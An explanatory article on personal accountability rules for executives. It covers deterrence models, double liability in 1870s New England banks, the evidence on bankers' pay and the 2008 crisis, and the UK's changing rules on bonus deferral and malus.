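# Personal accountability rules for executives, from banking to frontier AI

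## Why an executive's losses can be smaller than the harm

Personal accountability rules for executives are laws and regulations that make the people who run a company bear part of the consequences of its failures. Under some rules, the company holds back an executive's bonus for several years, cancels it or demands it back. Under others, a regulator makes a firm name the person responsible for each part of the business, and can fine or ban that person when something goes wrong there. A few rules allow prison sentences. Governments wrote many of the modern rules for banking after the 2008 financial crisis. People have only more recently asked whether such rules would suit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

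The economic argument for such rules begins with limited liability. A shareholder in a limited company can lose only the money invested; once the company's debts exceed its assets, its creditors bear any further losses. The effect is clearest in banks because they borrow most of what they lend. Suppose a bank funds £100 of loans with £5 from shareholders and £95 from depositors, and its managers can switch to loans that are equally likely to gain £10 or lose £20. The switch loses £5 on average, but the shareholders either gain £10 or lose £5, an average gain of £2.50. The depositors, or the public fund that insures them, lose £15 half the time and gain nothing otherwise.

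Lawmakers have known for as long as deposit-taking banks have existed that an executive's losses can be smaller than the harm they cause, as *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) points out. The older American remedy was double liability, under which a failed bank's shareholders could lose their investment and up to the same amount again. It was largely gone by 1933.

A hired manager adds a second gap, because a manager who takes more risk than the owners would choose can collect a bonus on this year's profit and owe nothing when the loss arrives later. Paying the manager in shares narrows that gap but leaves the one between shareholders and everybody else. In the Bank of England article *Bonus regulation*, Angeli and Gitay (2015) warn that where shareholders have a large appetite for risk, tying staff pay to shareholders' interests can produce more risk than a prudent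 supervisor would accept. Bonuses were large enough for this to matter, reaching 34% of all pay in UK finance and insurance in 2006, while variable pay was under 5% in most companies elsewhere.

### A model of the bet

A small model gives a sense of the distances involved. An executive can take a bet that brings the executive a gain G if it succeeds. It fails with probability p. After a failure, a penalty L reaches the executive with probability q, because investigators may never open a case, or may lose it. Counting only money, the penalty deters the executive only if

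p × q × L > (1 − p) × G

so that the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. This is a version of the standard economic theory of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, in its modern form, to Gary Becker in 1968.

Suppose an executive gains £10 million (G) if there is no failure, the chance of failure (p) is 5%, the chance that a failure leads to a penalty (q) is 10%, and the penalty (L) is £5 million. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.10 × £5 million, or £25,000. The expected gain is 0.95 × £10 million, or £9.5 million, which is 380 times as much. The penalty would have to exceed £1.9 billion to deter the executive. If every failure led to a penalty, one above £190 million would be enough.

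If a failure costs the public £1 billion, the expected public loss is £50 million. The bet then makes sense for society only if success brings more than about £53 million in total to everyone who gains from it. The executive will take it for £10 million even if no one else gains anything.

Polinsky and Shavell's benchmark for a fine is the harm divided by the chance of imposing the fine. Here that is £1 billion divided by 10%, or £10 billion, which would make the executive weigh the whole public loss. The £1.9 billion is lower because it only has to outweigh the executive's own gain, G. Halving G therefore deters as much as doubling the executive's loss, L.

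Most of the difficulty comes from rarity. With G still at £10 million, the penalty needed changes like this:

| Chance that the bet fails | Penalty needed if it follows one failure in ten | Penalty needed if it follows every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1.9 billion | £190 million |
| 20% | £400 million | £40 million |
| 50% | £100 million | £10 million |

The model leaves out several things that restrain executives. Many people are risk averse, meaning that they would give up some expected gain to avoid a chance of a large loss, so a smaller penalty would deter them. Executives also have consciences and care about their reputations and careers. Koudijs and colleagues allow that reputation, watchful depositors and the fear of losing expertise that is valuable only inside one bank may already restrain managers enough to make extra liability redundant. Some of these factors can be added to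 the calculation. If failure always ended a career worth another £20 million, the expected cost to the executive would rise by £1 million, to a little over a tenth of the expected gain.

Another omission has the opposite effect. Executives weigh penalties by their own estimate of p, so no penalty, however large, will deter one who is sure that the bet cannot fail.

### The limit of personal wealth

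Very few executives own £190 million, let alone £1.9 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people behave when a liability exceeds their assets. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings a liability of $30,000, because they would lose everything they own in both cases. Raising a fine beyond what a person owns therefore doesn't change their behaviour. An executive with £50 million who was certain to lose all of it after a failure would face an expected loss of £2.5 million, and would still take the £9.5 million bet.

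Once a fine has taken all of an executive's wealth, only prison can add to the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell would exhaust the person's wealth first, because a fine merely transfers money, while prison uses public money and harms the prisoner. They would add prison only where it prevents enough harm to justify it. But an executive weighing the risks would discount a prison sentence that prosecutors almost never obtain as steeply as a fine that regulators almost never impose. And if the first years in prison are the worst, as Polinsky and Shavell think likely, doubling the sentence less than doubles the loss the executive expects.

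A legislature can deter more harm with an executive's limited wealth by punishing the act instead of the outcome. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank, and the state can penalise it for using the tank or wait and penalise it for a spill. Suppose a supervisor catches reckless bets one time in ten, whether or not they fail. The 5% chance of failure then drops out of the left-hand side of the condition, and the penalty needed falls from £1.9 billion to £95 million. This requires someone to recognise a bad bet while it still looks like a good one, which is often difficult.

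Someone else may pay even the part of a penalty that an executive could afford. An indemnity is a company's promise to cover an executive's legal costs or penalties, and companies often back it with directors' and officers' insurance. If the employer and insurer together pay 80% of the £5 million penalty, the executive's expected cost drops from £25,000 to £5,000.

In Shavell's analysis, the effect of insurance on care depends on whether insurers can observe precautions. If they can, and set the premium accordingly, the premium replaces the penalty as an incentive and the customer takes proper care. If they cannot, insurance weakens the motive to be careful. Shavell's example of a precaution that insurers cannot observe is how well an electricity company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An executive's judgement is surely closer to training than to a safety device an inspector can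 check. Banning the insurance would restore the motive, but it may also deter people from worthwhile activities.

### Holding back pay and taking it back

Pay has an advantage over fines because the company can hold the money until it knows more. Deferral means paying part of a bonus years after awarding it, so that the company can still reduce it. Malus means reducing or cancelling that part before it is paid, and clawback means recovering pay that the executive has already received.

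Angeli and Gitay give the example of a £500,000 bonus. The bank pays £200,000 at once and defers the rest in three yearly instalments of £100,000. If a serious failing comes to light in the second year, the bank can use malus to cancel the last two instalments, which leaves the employee with £300,000. The bank can recover that £300,000 only through clawback, which means pursuing a person who may have spent the money.

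Each tool needs a trigger, the event or conduct that allows the cut. A fault-based trigger requires a finding that the executive did something wrong or fell short of a standard of care. An automatic trigger requires only an event, such as a loss or a corrected set of accounts, regardless of blame. In the UK rules that Angeli and Gitay described, which regulators have since changed, a bad downturn in the bank's results could justify malus but was not among the minimum grounds for clawback. Koudijs and colleagues observe that most clawback proposals likewise punish explicit wrongdoing and do not discourage risk-taking as such, so an executive who took a lawful, well-documented but terrible bet would keep the money.

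The main argument for automatic triggers is that they raise q, the chance of a penalty after a failure. Nobody has to prove anything, so q can approach 100%, which in the model is enough to cut the penalty needed by nine-tenths. Angeli and Gitay describe one such device, a bonus paid as debt that automatically absorbs losses once the bank's capital falls below a set level. Banks had made very little use of it. It was costly to set up, and recipients disliked pay that could shrink but not grow.

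Polinsky and Shavell note that a fault rule spares careful, risk-averse people the threat of a penalty they could not have avoided. Shavell adds that it also induces more care from people with limited assets, because proper care removes their liability altogether, whereas under an automatic rule it only makes liability less likely. But someone has to decide what proper care was and whether the executive took it. Errors in either direction weaken deterrence, because they shrink the difference between the penalties that careless and careful people can expect. A fault rule also leaves careful people free to do too much of a dangerous activity, since they are not liable for harm that occurs despite their care.

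In the model, deferring a single bonus has only a small effect. If the company pays the £10 million on early profits, before anyone knows whether the bet has failed, the executive keeps it in every case. A perfect malus rule, which cancels the deferred bonus whenever the bet fails, lowers its expected value only from £10 million to £9.5 million. Unpaid bonuses from earlier years have a stronger effect. An executive with £60 million of those, all forfeited on failure, would refuse any bet with more than a one-in-seven chance of failing, but would still take the 5% bet.

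### The dispute over 2008

Commentators disagree about whether any of this describes what bankers did before 2008. The Wall Street investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed that year, and the men who had led them each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak of the share price in early 2007. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have been the problem, because people with that much to lose must have failed to see the danger.

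*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) used securities filings to calculate how much the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman made from their banks between 2000 and 2008. Cash bonuses came to more than $300 million at Bear Stearns and more than $150 million at Lehman, and neither bank recovered any of that money after the collapse. The executives made far more by selling shares, which brought the totals to about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman. After subtracting the value of what the executives already held at the start of 2000, Bebchuk and colleagues put their net gains at more than $650 million at Bear Stearns and $400 million at Lehman. Shareholders who kept their shares throughout the period lost most of their investment.

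Both banks had made executives wait five years before selling most share awards. The wait made little difference to people who had been there for decades, because they could sell another year's batch every year. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore suggest clawing back bonuses when the results behind them don't last, and letting executives sell only a small part of their holdings each year, perhaps 10%.

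Because the executives made a net gain over nine years, their losses do not rule out bad incentives. Bebchuk and colleagues say they cannot establish whether those incentives changed any decision. The gain also does not show that recklessness made the executives richer. They would have been much richer had their banks survived, as Bebchuk and colleagues accept, and the shares they still held in 2008 show that they did not expect the banks to fail.

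In *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when the chief executive's interests were closer to the shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. The working-paper version, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), covers 95 large American banks and measures each chief executive's stake by how many dollars they gained when the share price rose 1%. A stake one standard deviation larger (a typical step up within the group) was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The result was statistically weak when they measured the stake as the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned. After allowing for other differences between banks, they found that large cash bonuses and option awards did not predict worse returns.

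More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales in 2007 and 2008. The average loss on shares was about $31 million, though the median was only $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the crisis cannot be blamed on a lack of alignment with shareholders. They think it more likely that well-aligned chief executives took risks that looked good for shareholders but turned out badly.

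The two sets of findings can be reconciled, because executives can sell shares steadily for years, as they did at Bear Stearns and Lehman, and still hold a fortune when the crash surprises them. But the findings support different reforms. If the problem was that executives cashed out early, the remedy is longer deferral of pay and clawback. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right, giving executives more shares, or shareholders more say over pay, would not have helped and might have hurt.

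Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) argue in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that executives who hold shares in a heavily indebted bank get part of every gain but are spared the losses that fall on bondholders, depositors and taxpayers. On this view, a chief executive whose interests perfectly match those of shareholders is part of the problem, and reform has to expose executives to losses that shareholders escape. The harder challenge for reformers is that chief executives may simply not have foreseen the losses, in which case a penalty helps only if it makes them look harder for risks. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann reply that incentives to take excessive risks are worth removing anyway, because they could cause the damage next time.

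Older evidence suggests that the effect of a manager's shareholding depends on how much the manager can lose. Koudijs and colleagues cite work by Carlson and Calomiris on the American banking crisis of 1893, when banks were less likely to fail if their managers owned more of the shares, the reverse of the pattern in 2008. Koudijs and colleagues suggest this may be because banks in the 1890s had borrowed less and their shareholders faced double liability.

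## Bankers' family property at risk: New England, 1867 to 1880

Studies that compare managers who own many shares with managers who own few have a weakness, because managers choose how much to own. To address this, Koudijs and colleagues studied New England's national banks from 1867 to 1880, when the date of a banker's wedding helped determine how much he could lose. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, supervised these banks.

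The president of such a bank ran it and usually owned a large part of it. Among the hundred or so presidents whose holdings are on record, the median holding was 12% of the bank's shares and the average was 20%. He drew a flat salary with no bonus. If the bank failed and could not cover its debts, double liability let the Comptroller bill him for up to the paid-in value of his shares. At a bank with $200,000 of paid-in capital, about the median, a president with 12% of the shares held $24,000 in stock and could owe up to $24,000 more. The median president's household reported assets of roughly $60,000 in 1870, before debts.

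Under the old common law, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable property and the income from her land when they married, and his creditors could claim both. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed married women's property acts, which protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The acts covered only new marriages, because the US Constitution bars states from impairing existing contracts. They also did not protect property the husband had transferred to his wife.

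A president who married before his state's act therefore had the whole household's property at stake, while one who married after it (a "protected" president, in the study's terms) could lose only his own. Koudijs and colleagues estimate that if wives owned half of the household's property, double liability would have threatened the wife's half in 55% of cases. In the other cases the acts changed little, so the average effect probably understates the effect where the wife's property was at risk.

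### Elijah Drew and the Eleventh Ward Bank

Elijah Drew, a former lumber merchant from Maine, was one of the protected presidents. He remarried in 1855, after Massachusetts passed its act. In 1872 he started the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston, where his 451 of the 3,000 shares were worth about $45,000. A year later his wife, Hannah Haynes, inherited $250,000 from her father. Drew's own money was in real estate, most of it apparently mortgaged.

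The federal examiner complained from the start about low cash reserves and creative bookkeeping. Drew had lent one borrower, H. M. Bearce, more than the legal limit of 10% of the bank's paid-in capital. He had recorded the loans as safe commercial paper (short-term bills backed by trade), although they depended on speculative property in Houston, Texas. When loans went bad, Drew made new ones to replace them, and he ignored the examiner's advice to stop paying dividends. He also had the bank guarantee risky loans and sell them on, so it earned a margin if the borrowers paid but bore the losses if they defaulted.

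Bearce defaulted in January 1877, depositors ran on the bank, and it went into liquidation. The Comptroller claimed $140,000 from Drew, partly for double liability on his shares and partly because he had personally endorsed many of the bank's loans, but recovered nothing. Drew's main asset, an apartment building called the Commonwealth Hotel, was appraised at $266,000 and had debts of $380,000. Hannah Drew at first promised to support the bank, but withdrew the offer when she learned the size of the losses and then claimed some of her husband's remaining assets as hers. If the couple had married before the act, creditors could have pursued at least the movable part of her inheritance.

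Drew might have been reckless under any marriage law, and not every protected president who took risks failed. Edwin McNeil of Litchfield, Connecticut, lent mostly to a local railroad, which the examiner considered a breach of the rules. The railroad did well through the depression, and McNeil kept collecting dividends on more than a third of his bank's shares.

### Comparing presidents of the same age and county

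Koudijs and colleagues traced 546 of the region's 687 bank presidents through marriage records and the census. Protected presidents were about ten years younger on average, and younger men may take more risk. To separate the law's effect from such personal differences, the researchers compared presidents in the same county and year who were similar in age and had first married at a similar age.

States passed their acts at different times, so a man of a given age might be protected in Rhode Island but not in Vermont. Among presidents in the same county, much of the remaining variation comes from remarriage. For example, suppose two Massachusetts presidents were born in 1810 and first married in 1835. If one was widowed and remarried in 1857, creditors could not take his second wife's property, while all of the other household's property remained exposed. About 45% of protected presidents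 had remarried, compared with 11% of the rest.

A wife's death is close to random, but whether a widower remarries, and whom, is less so, so the researchers ran several checks. Controlling for the wealth of both spouses' families left the estimated effect on borrowing unchanged. There was no sign in the marriage dates that men had delayed their weddings until an act passed. Banks that already borrowed more were slightly more likely to appoint a protected president, but the difference was not statistically significant.

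The study measured risk by how much a bank borrowed, whether it admitted that loans had gone bad, whether it broke the lending rules, and how much it lost in the depression that followed the Panic of 1873. The estimates are from the 2018 working paper, and the ranges reflect different sets of controls for place and age.

| Measure | Average bank | Banks with protected presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities as a share of capital, 1867–73 | 134% | 7 to 11 points higher |
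| Share of loans written down, 1870–73 | under 0.5% | 0.4 to 0.5 points lower |
| Loans over the 10% limit, peak share after 1873 | 6% | 3 to 4 points higher |
| Loans secured on real estate, peak share after 1873 | 4% | 2 to 3 points higher |
| Total profit as a share of capital, 1873–78 | 26% | 3 to 5 points lower |
| Change in deposits, 1873–78 | about zero | 11% to 13% lower |
| Change in lending, 1873–78 | down 10% | a further 7% to 11% lower |

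The effects are moderate. The extra borrowing would move a bank from the median to about the 66th percentile. Protected presidents reported as many overdue loans as the others but wrote fewer of them off, and a bank that wrote off bad loans typically had to cut its dividend. The estimates for write-offs and profits are the least certain, and some are not statistically significant by the usual standard. When the researchers compared the same bank under different presidents, the effect on borrowing fell to 4.5 points and the effect on write-offs was no longer distinguishable from zero, though few banks changed president in those years.

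Heavier borrowing explains little of the later damage. Holding it constant reduces the effects on profits, deposits and lending by only 6% to 13%, so the choice of loans and the response to the panic probably mattered more.

The strongest reason to think that liability caused the difference is that the gap in both borrowing and later losses was widest among the men whom the acts protected most, those whose wives' families were rich relative to their own. A general difference between remarried men and others would not obviously produce that pattern. In the version that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2021, Koudijs and colleagues again report the largest effects for the bankers whose liability fell most, and describe some of the extra loans as fraudulent.

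### A test for lost investment

The benefit of safer banks would be smaller if their presidents turned away good but risky borrowers. To test for this, Koudijs and colleagues analyzed 912 firms from a sample of about 1,000 in the 1870 Census of Manufactures. They checked whether each firm used steam power, which was replacing water power and required a large upfront payment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam. The share of that capital under protected presidents made no difference.

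This is weak evidence that caution did no economic harm. The census does not record who lent to whom, so a firm refused by a cautious president could have borrowed from another bank in the same county and still appear as a success. Steam was also only one kind of investment, and the data omit firms that never opened because they could not get a loan. The estimate is imprecise too. Based on a rough calculation from its margin of error, the data cannot rule out that firms were 11 percentage points more likely to use steam in a county where protected presidents managed $1 million of bank capital than in one where they managed none.

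However, banks with protected presidents cut their lending more after the panic. This left local businesses with less credit in the depression, whatever extra credit the banks had offered during the boom.

### Evidence on shareholders in general

Most other research on double liability concerns all of a bank's shareholders, whether or not they ran it. In *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, Esty (1998) found that American banks under stricter liability between 1900 and 1915 held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add to them when their net worth fell. In *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, Mitchener and Richardson (2013) found that between 1910 and 1955 banks borrowed less in American states where the law made owners liable for more than their investment. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports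 a similar relationship in Britain. In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, Grossman (2001) also found that banks took less risk under double liability, but that it did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread.

The largest study of widespread distress reached a result more favourable to double liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) followed about 4,200 state-regulated banks through the Great Depression, pairing states that had double liability with neighbours that had ordinary limited liability. The rate of distress was 29% higher at the limited-liability banks. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, a common way of dealing with a failing bank.

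Haelim Anderson, Daniel Barth and Dong Beom Choi are more sceptical. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they compare banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state banks did not. They found no significant difference in cash or capital before the Depression. They attribute this to depositors having less reason to watch a bank when they can be repaid from shareholders' own money, which offsets the shareholders' greater caution. During the Depression, limited-liability banks lost deposits faster, by 2.75 percentage points every six months.

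Aldunate and colleagues interpret such withdrawals as a sign that the limited-liability banks were financially weaker. They too found that borrowing and cash holdings looked much the same before the crash. If the banks did differ in risk, it was probably in the quality of their loans, which published balance sheets did not show. That would fit New England, where heavier borrowing also explained little of the damage.

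Aldunate (2021), summarizing the Depression study, conjectures that double liability worked mainly through directors and managers, who typically owned many shares. The Depression comparison cannot separate the effect of their liability from that of passive shareholders' liability. The New England study comes closer to isolating the effect on managers, because every bank in it had double liability and only the president's household exposure varied.

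### Liability without fault

To enforce double liability, the Comptroller had to show only that the bank could not pay its debts. Rules that depended on fault also existed but seem to have had little force. According to Koudijs and colleagues, the Comptroller could punish a bank that broke the lending rules only by revoking its charter, which he seldom did, and legal proceedings against bank officers usually concerned outright fraud. Three banks in Providence, all with protected presidents, lent far more than the legal limit to the textile manufacturer A. & W. Sprague. After Sprague went bankrupt, the banks wrote off around 80% of their loans. The presidents lost their posts, but nobody took them to court.

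Every president faced the same weakly enforced rules, but those with more to lose if their bank failed broke them less often. Automatic liability for losses thus seems to have improved conduct that the fault-based rules were failing to control. But the comparison cannot show how well automatic liability would have worked relative to an enforced fault-based rule.

Shareholders were liable automatically, but the Comptroller still had to collect the money. Of the $6.8 million he assessed between 1870 and 1879, he eventually collected only 41%, because some shareholders were insolvent and others could not be reached. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) puts the share at 52% over the whole life of the rule, and at about 75% in Massachusetts and New Hampshire. In the deterrence model's terms, the chance of a penalty after a failure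 was high, but the penalty was often smaller than the law provided.

The rule also gave managers who owned shares a reason to close a weak bank while it could still repay its depositors. By 1937, 5,907 of the 14,394 national banks ever chartered had gone into voluntary liquidation. Tufts and Tufts note that researchers have attributed these liquidations to double liability, though banks also close for other reasons.

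Double liability ended because it applied even to shareholders who did not run the bank. Mitchener and Richardson describe how bank shares spread in the 1920s to people who had bought them in the boom or inherited them, and who had little or no ability to monitor the bank. In the Depression, these shareholders received bills for failures they could not have prevented, often when they were already in financial trouble. Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1935 that let national banks drop double liability, and turned to deposit insurance and stricter capital rules instead. Confining liability to the people who run a bank would have met most of the objection to double liability, but it would not have protected a careful president whose bank failed because of a depression.

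Several features of the 1870s make the results hard to apply to a large modern company. Few chief executives of big banks own close to 12% of the shares, or control lending as completely as a New England president did. Bank losses were also frequent enough for a president to take them seriously. Deposits were uninsured, so depositors had reason to restrain a reckless president. Insured depositors have much less reason to do so, which could make a manager's own liability more important now, or leave it too small to offset the gains from taking big risks with insured deposits.

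The hardest difference to allow for is that most modern rules, including the UK's Senior Managers Regime, penalise executives only if they were at fault. An unprotected New England president could lose his house over a bank failure however carefully he had behaved.

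## Bonus deferral and malus at UK banks

The pay rules that governments wrote after 2008 put at risk the part of a banker's bonus that the bank has not yet paid. The UK has rewritten its rules several times, most recently in October 2025. Researchers know a fair amount about how those rules changed pay, but much less about whether they changed risk-taking.

### From three years to seven, then back to four

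The UK rules grew out of the Principles for Sound Compensation Practices, published in 2009 by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, central banks and finance ministries. The UK's Remuneration Code followed in 2010. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) sets out its original terms. A large bank had to defer at least 40% of the bonus of each material risk taker, an employee whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk. The minimum was 60% for directors of significant firms and for anyone with a bonus above £500,000. The minimum deferral period was "three to five years", which for most banks meant three. At least half of the bonus had to be in shares or similar instruments.

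In 2014 an EU rule capped a material risk taker's bonus at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The cap was meant to reduce the initial reward for a bad bet.

Responsibility for these rules is shared by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises their conduct. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards urged regulators to defer a substantial part of bankers' pay for up to ten years, because problems in banking can take that long to surface. The PRA and FCA's *Strengthening the alignment of risk and reward* (2015) set minimum deferral periods of seven years for senior managers, five for risk managers and three to five for other material risk takers, starting with bonuses for 2016.

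The PRA and FCA later explained the choice of seven years in *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper on reforming the rules. A range of five to seven years roughly matched the length of a business cycle, and they thought the results of most risky decisions would appear within it. Some results take longer to appear. Between 2011 and 2017, for example, banks paid fines and compensation for payment protection insurance activities that had been under way at least a decade earlier.

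The PRA and FCA began loosening the rules by removing the bonus cap from 31 October 2023. They argued that the cap had pushed up salaries and allowances because it did not limit total pay. A bank cannot claw back salaries and allowances when a past failing is discovered, and it has trouble cutting them in a downturn. The regulators also said that leading financial centres outside the EU did not routinely impose a cap, and that the cap discouraged bankers from moving to the UK.

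A year later the PRA and FCA proposed to shorten deferral to five years for senior managers and four for everybody else. The final rules, *PS21/25* (2025), set a single minimum of four years. They also let banks pay senior managers the first deferred instalment after one year instead of three, and applied the 60% rate only to the part of a bonus above £660,000.

The regulators gave several reasons. Banks had complained that a seven-year wait made it hard to recruit from abroad and from other industries, such as technology. Most other countries required shorter periods. The PRA's analysis found that banks had discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years of the decisions behind them. Fewer than half had emerged within three years, and the regulators did not adopt the three-year minimum that one respondent had requested. They also believed that long deferral had led banks to shift pay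 from bonuses into salaries.

### A bonus of £1 million

To see the effect of these changes, suppose a bank gives a senior manager a £1 million bonus and pays it as quickly as the rules allow.

Under the 2010 rules, the bank defers £600,000 and pays it in three yearly instalments of £200,000. Under the rules that applied from 2016, it defers the same amount but pays it in five yearly instalments of £120,000, from the third anniversary to the seventh. Under the 2025 rules, it defers 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). It pays the total of £468,000 in four yearly instalments of £117,000.

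The table shows how much of the bonus the bank could still cancel through malus after making each year's payment.

| Time since the award | 2010 rules | 2016 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the award | £600,000 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 year | £400,000 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 years | £200,000 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 years | £0 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 years | £0 | £360,000 | £0 |
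| 5 years | £0 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 years | £0 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 years | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The PRA and FCA (2025) announced the change as a cut from eight years to four. The eight years include up to a year in which a banker had received deferred shares but could not yet sell them. The banker still lost money if the share price fell in that year, but the bank could no longer use malus.

Each deferred pound is now paid after an average of two and a half years, compared with five years under the 2016 rules and two under the 2010 rules. Unpaid bonuses accumulate, so a senior manager who gets a £1 million bonus every year would have had £3 million unpaid at any time under the 2016 rules. Under the new rules the figure is £1.17 million, close to the £1.2 million under the 2010 rules.

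Suppose a failed bet would cost this manager every unpaid bonus, while a successful one would bring in an extra £1 million. In the deterrence model, the manager would have refused the bet under the 2016 rules if the chance of failure was above 25%, but under the 2025 rules would refuse it only if the chance was above 46%.

If fewer than half of adverse outcomes emerge within three years, as in the PRA's figures, then in more than half of cases this schedule lets the bank cancel at most £117,000 of the £1 million by the time it learns of the problem, and in 30% of cases it can cancel nothing.

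To address this, regulators expect banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation. Banks can also cut a person's bonuses from other years, and they can claw back bonuses for at least five years after an award. These safeguards help, but a freeze works only if the investigation starts in time, a bank can cut other bonuses only if the person has some, and clawback is harder to enforce than malus.

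The PRA and FCA call these figures "indicative rather than definitive". They come from reports that large banks filed between 2018 and 2022, a period without a crisis like that of 2008. The panel that reviews the PRA's cost-benefit analyses pointed out that the first draft discussed only the 70% of events that banks found within four years. The PRA then added a discussion of the other 30% and concluded that it could tolerate the risk.

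Banks may defer bonuses for longer than the four-year minimum. But the PRA and FCA also let them apply the shorter schedule to bonuses awarded in earlier years and not yet paid. A bank that does so gives up some of its power to withhold pay from people for risks they have already taken.

### How a longer wait can reduce care

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) shows why making bankers wait longer for a bonus may not make them more careful. In its model, a manager can work hard at controlling risk or neglect it, and nobody else can see which. Neglect raises the chance that the bank will fail, both this year and for years to come. The only evidence about the manager's work is whether the bank is still standing, and that evidence improves with time.

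To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing each year under a careful manager and a 3% chance under a careless one. The bank promises the manager a £1 million bonus on a future date if it survives until then. The manager is impatient and values £1.10 next year the same as £1 today.

| Years until the bonus | Value today to a careful manager | Value lost by being careless |
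|---|---|---|
| 1 | £900,000 | £18,000 |
| 4 | £656,000 | £51,000 |
| 7 | £478,000 | £64,000 |
| 15 | £206,000 | £54,000 |

The penalty for carelessness more than triples when a bonus is deferred for seven years instead of one, because the extra chance of failure accumulates. At fifteen years the penalty is smaller than at seven, because the manager hardly cares about money that far in the future. Hoffmann and colleagues call these two effects the information channel and the compensation value channel.

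The table holds the bonus at £1 million, but a real bank could respond to a longer wait by raising the bonus or replacing part of it with salary. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore centre their model on the shareholders. Shareholders who expect the government to rescue the bank can borrow too cheaply and do not bear the full cost of failure, so they write contracts that encourage less care than society would want. A deferral rule leaves that preference unchanged and alters only what different amounts of care cost them.

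A minimum deferral period works like a tax on pay contracts. It leads shareholders to choose more careful management only if it raises the cost of employing a careless manager more than the cost of employing a careful one. Whether it does depends partly on what the manager could earn elsewhere.

If rival employers compete hard for a manager, competition sets the total value of the pay package. A bank that wants the manager to take more care then has to tie the pay to better evidence, which means paying later. Banks that want the most care therefore already pay late, and a rule that requires slightly more deferral than a bank wanting little care would choose costs them nothing. The rule does raise costs for the bank that wants little care, and its cheapest response is to ask for more care, so the rule works as intended.

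When a manager has poor alternatives, the bank can encourage more care by paying the bonus later or by making it bigger. If a bigger, earlier bonus is cheaper, a deferral rule makes care relatively more expensive, so the bank settles for less of it. The rule helps only if the evidence gained by waiting is worth more when the manager is more careful, which will be true of only some jobs.

Very long deferral reduces care in both cases, because a bank must offer a larger bonus to get more care, and a larger bonus costs more to delay. Once the required period is long enough, this effect outweighs all the others.

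Clawback of bonuses adds nothing in this model. A bank that has to wait until the fourth year to pay a bonus will make the payment depend on the bank surviving until then anyway. If it faces strong competition for staff, it will also turn part of the bonus into salary, which current clawback rules do not cover. Hoffmann and colleagues find that clawback could help if it covered salary too.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp would prefer to make shareholders put up more of the bank's money, since shareholders with more to lose will write more careful pay contracts themselves. Their summary for non-specialists (2021), which has the same title as the paper, describes bad pay contracts as "merely a symptom" of excessive borrowing. They would use moderate deferral only when governments cannot raise capital requirements enough, and would aim it at people with lucrative alternatives. Their view fits Fahlenbrach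 and Stulz's account of 2008, in which chief executives took the risks that suited their shareholders.

The model does not define "moderate" deferral in years, so it cannot settle whether the UK was right to abandon seven-year deferral. But it complicates one of the regulators' reasons for the change, which was that British banks were struggling to compete for talent. The model predicts that moderate deferral reliably increases care only when competition for talent is strong. The model is also narrow, because its only signal of bad risk management is the failure of the whole bank, whereas a real bank can use malus after a much smaller failing that comes to light sooner.

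### Two laboratory experiments

Bank of England researchers have tested malus and the bonus cap by paying volunteers under different rules. In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (2018), Harris, Mercieca and colleagues gave one group a bonus in proportion to the returns on their investments, with no deduction for losses. Other groups did the same task under a cap or a malus rule. The group with the unrestricted bonus took more risk than those under either restriction.

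This difference shrank significantly when participants had to reach a performance target before they could earn any bonus, whether the target was fixed or depended on how others performed. The cap also seemed to reduce the effort participants put into searching for projects, while malus had no statistically significant effect on effort. On this evidence, malus is the better tool because it restrains risk without making people work less.

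Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a second experiment, published in 2020, in which 253 participants made investment decisions for an imaginary bank. When the bonus depended only on a participant's own results, both the cap and malus again reduced risk-taking. Participants took greater risks when the bonus depended on beating others, and the cap and malus then reduced risk-taking significantly less.

A likely explanation is that cautious people in a contest have little to lose. Someone who invests safely and finishes behind a lucky rival gets no bonus, so malus has nothing to take away, while gambling at least offers a chance of winning. A bank that ranks its traders against one another may create the same problem, however long it defers their bonuses.

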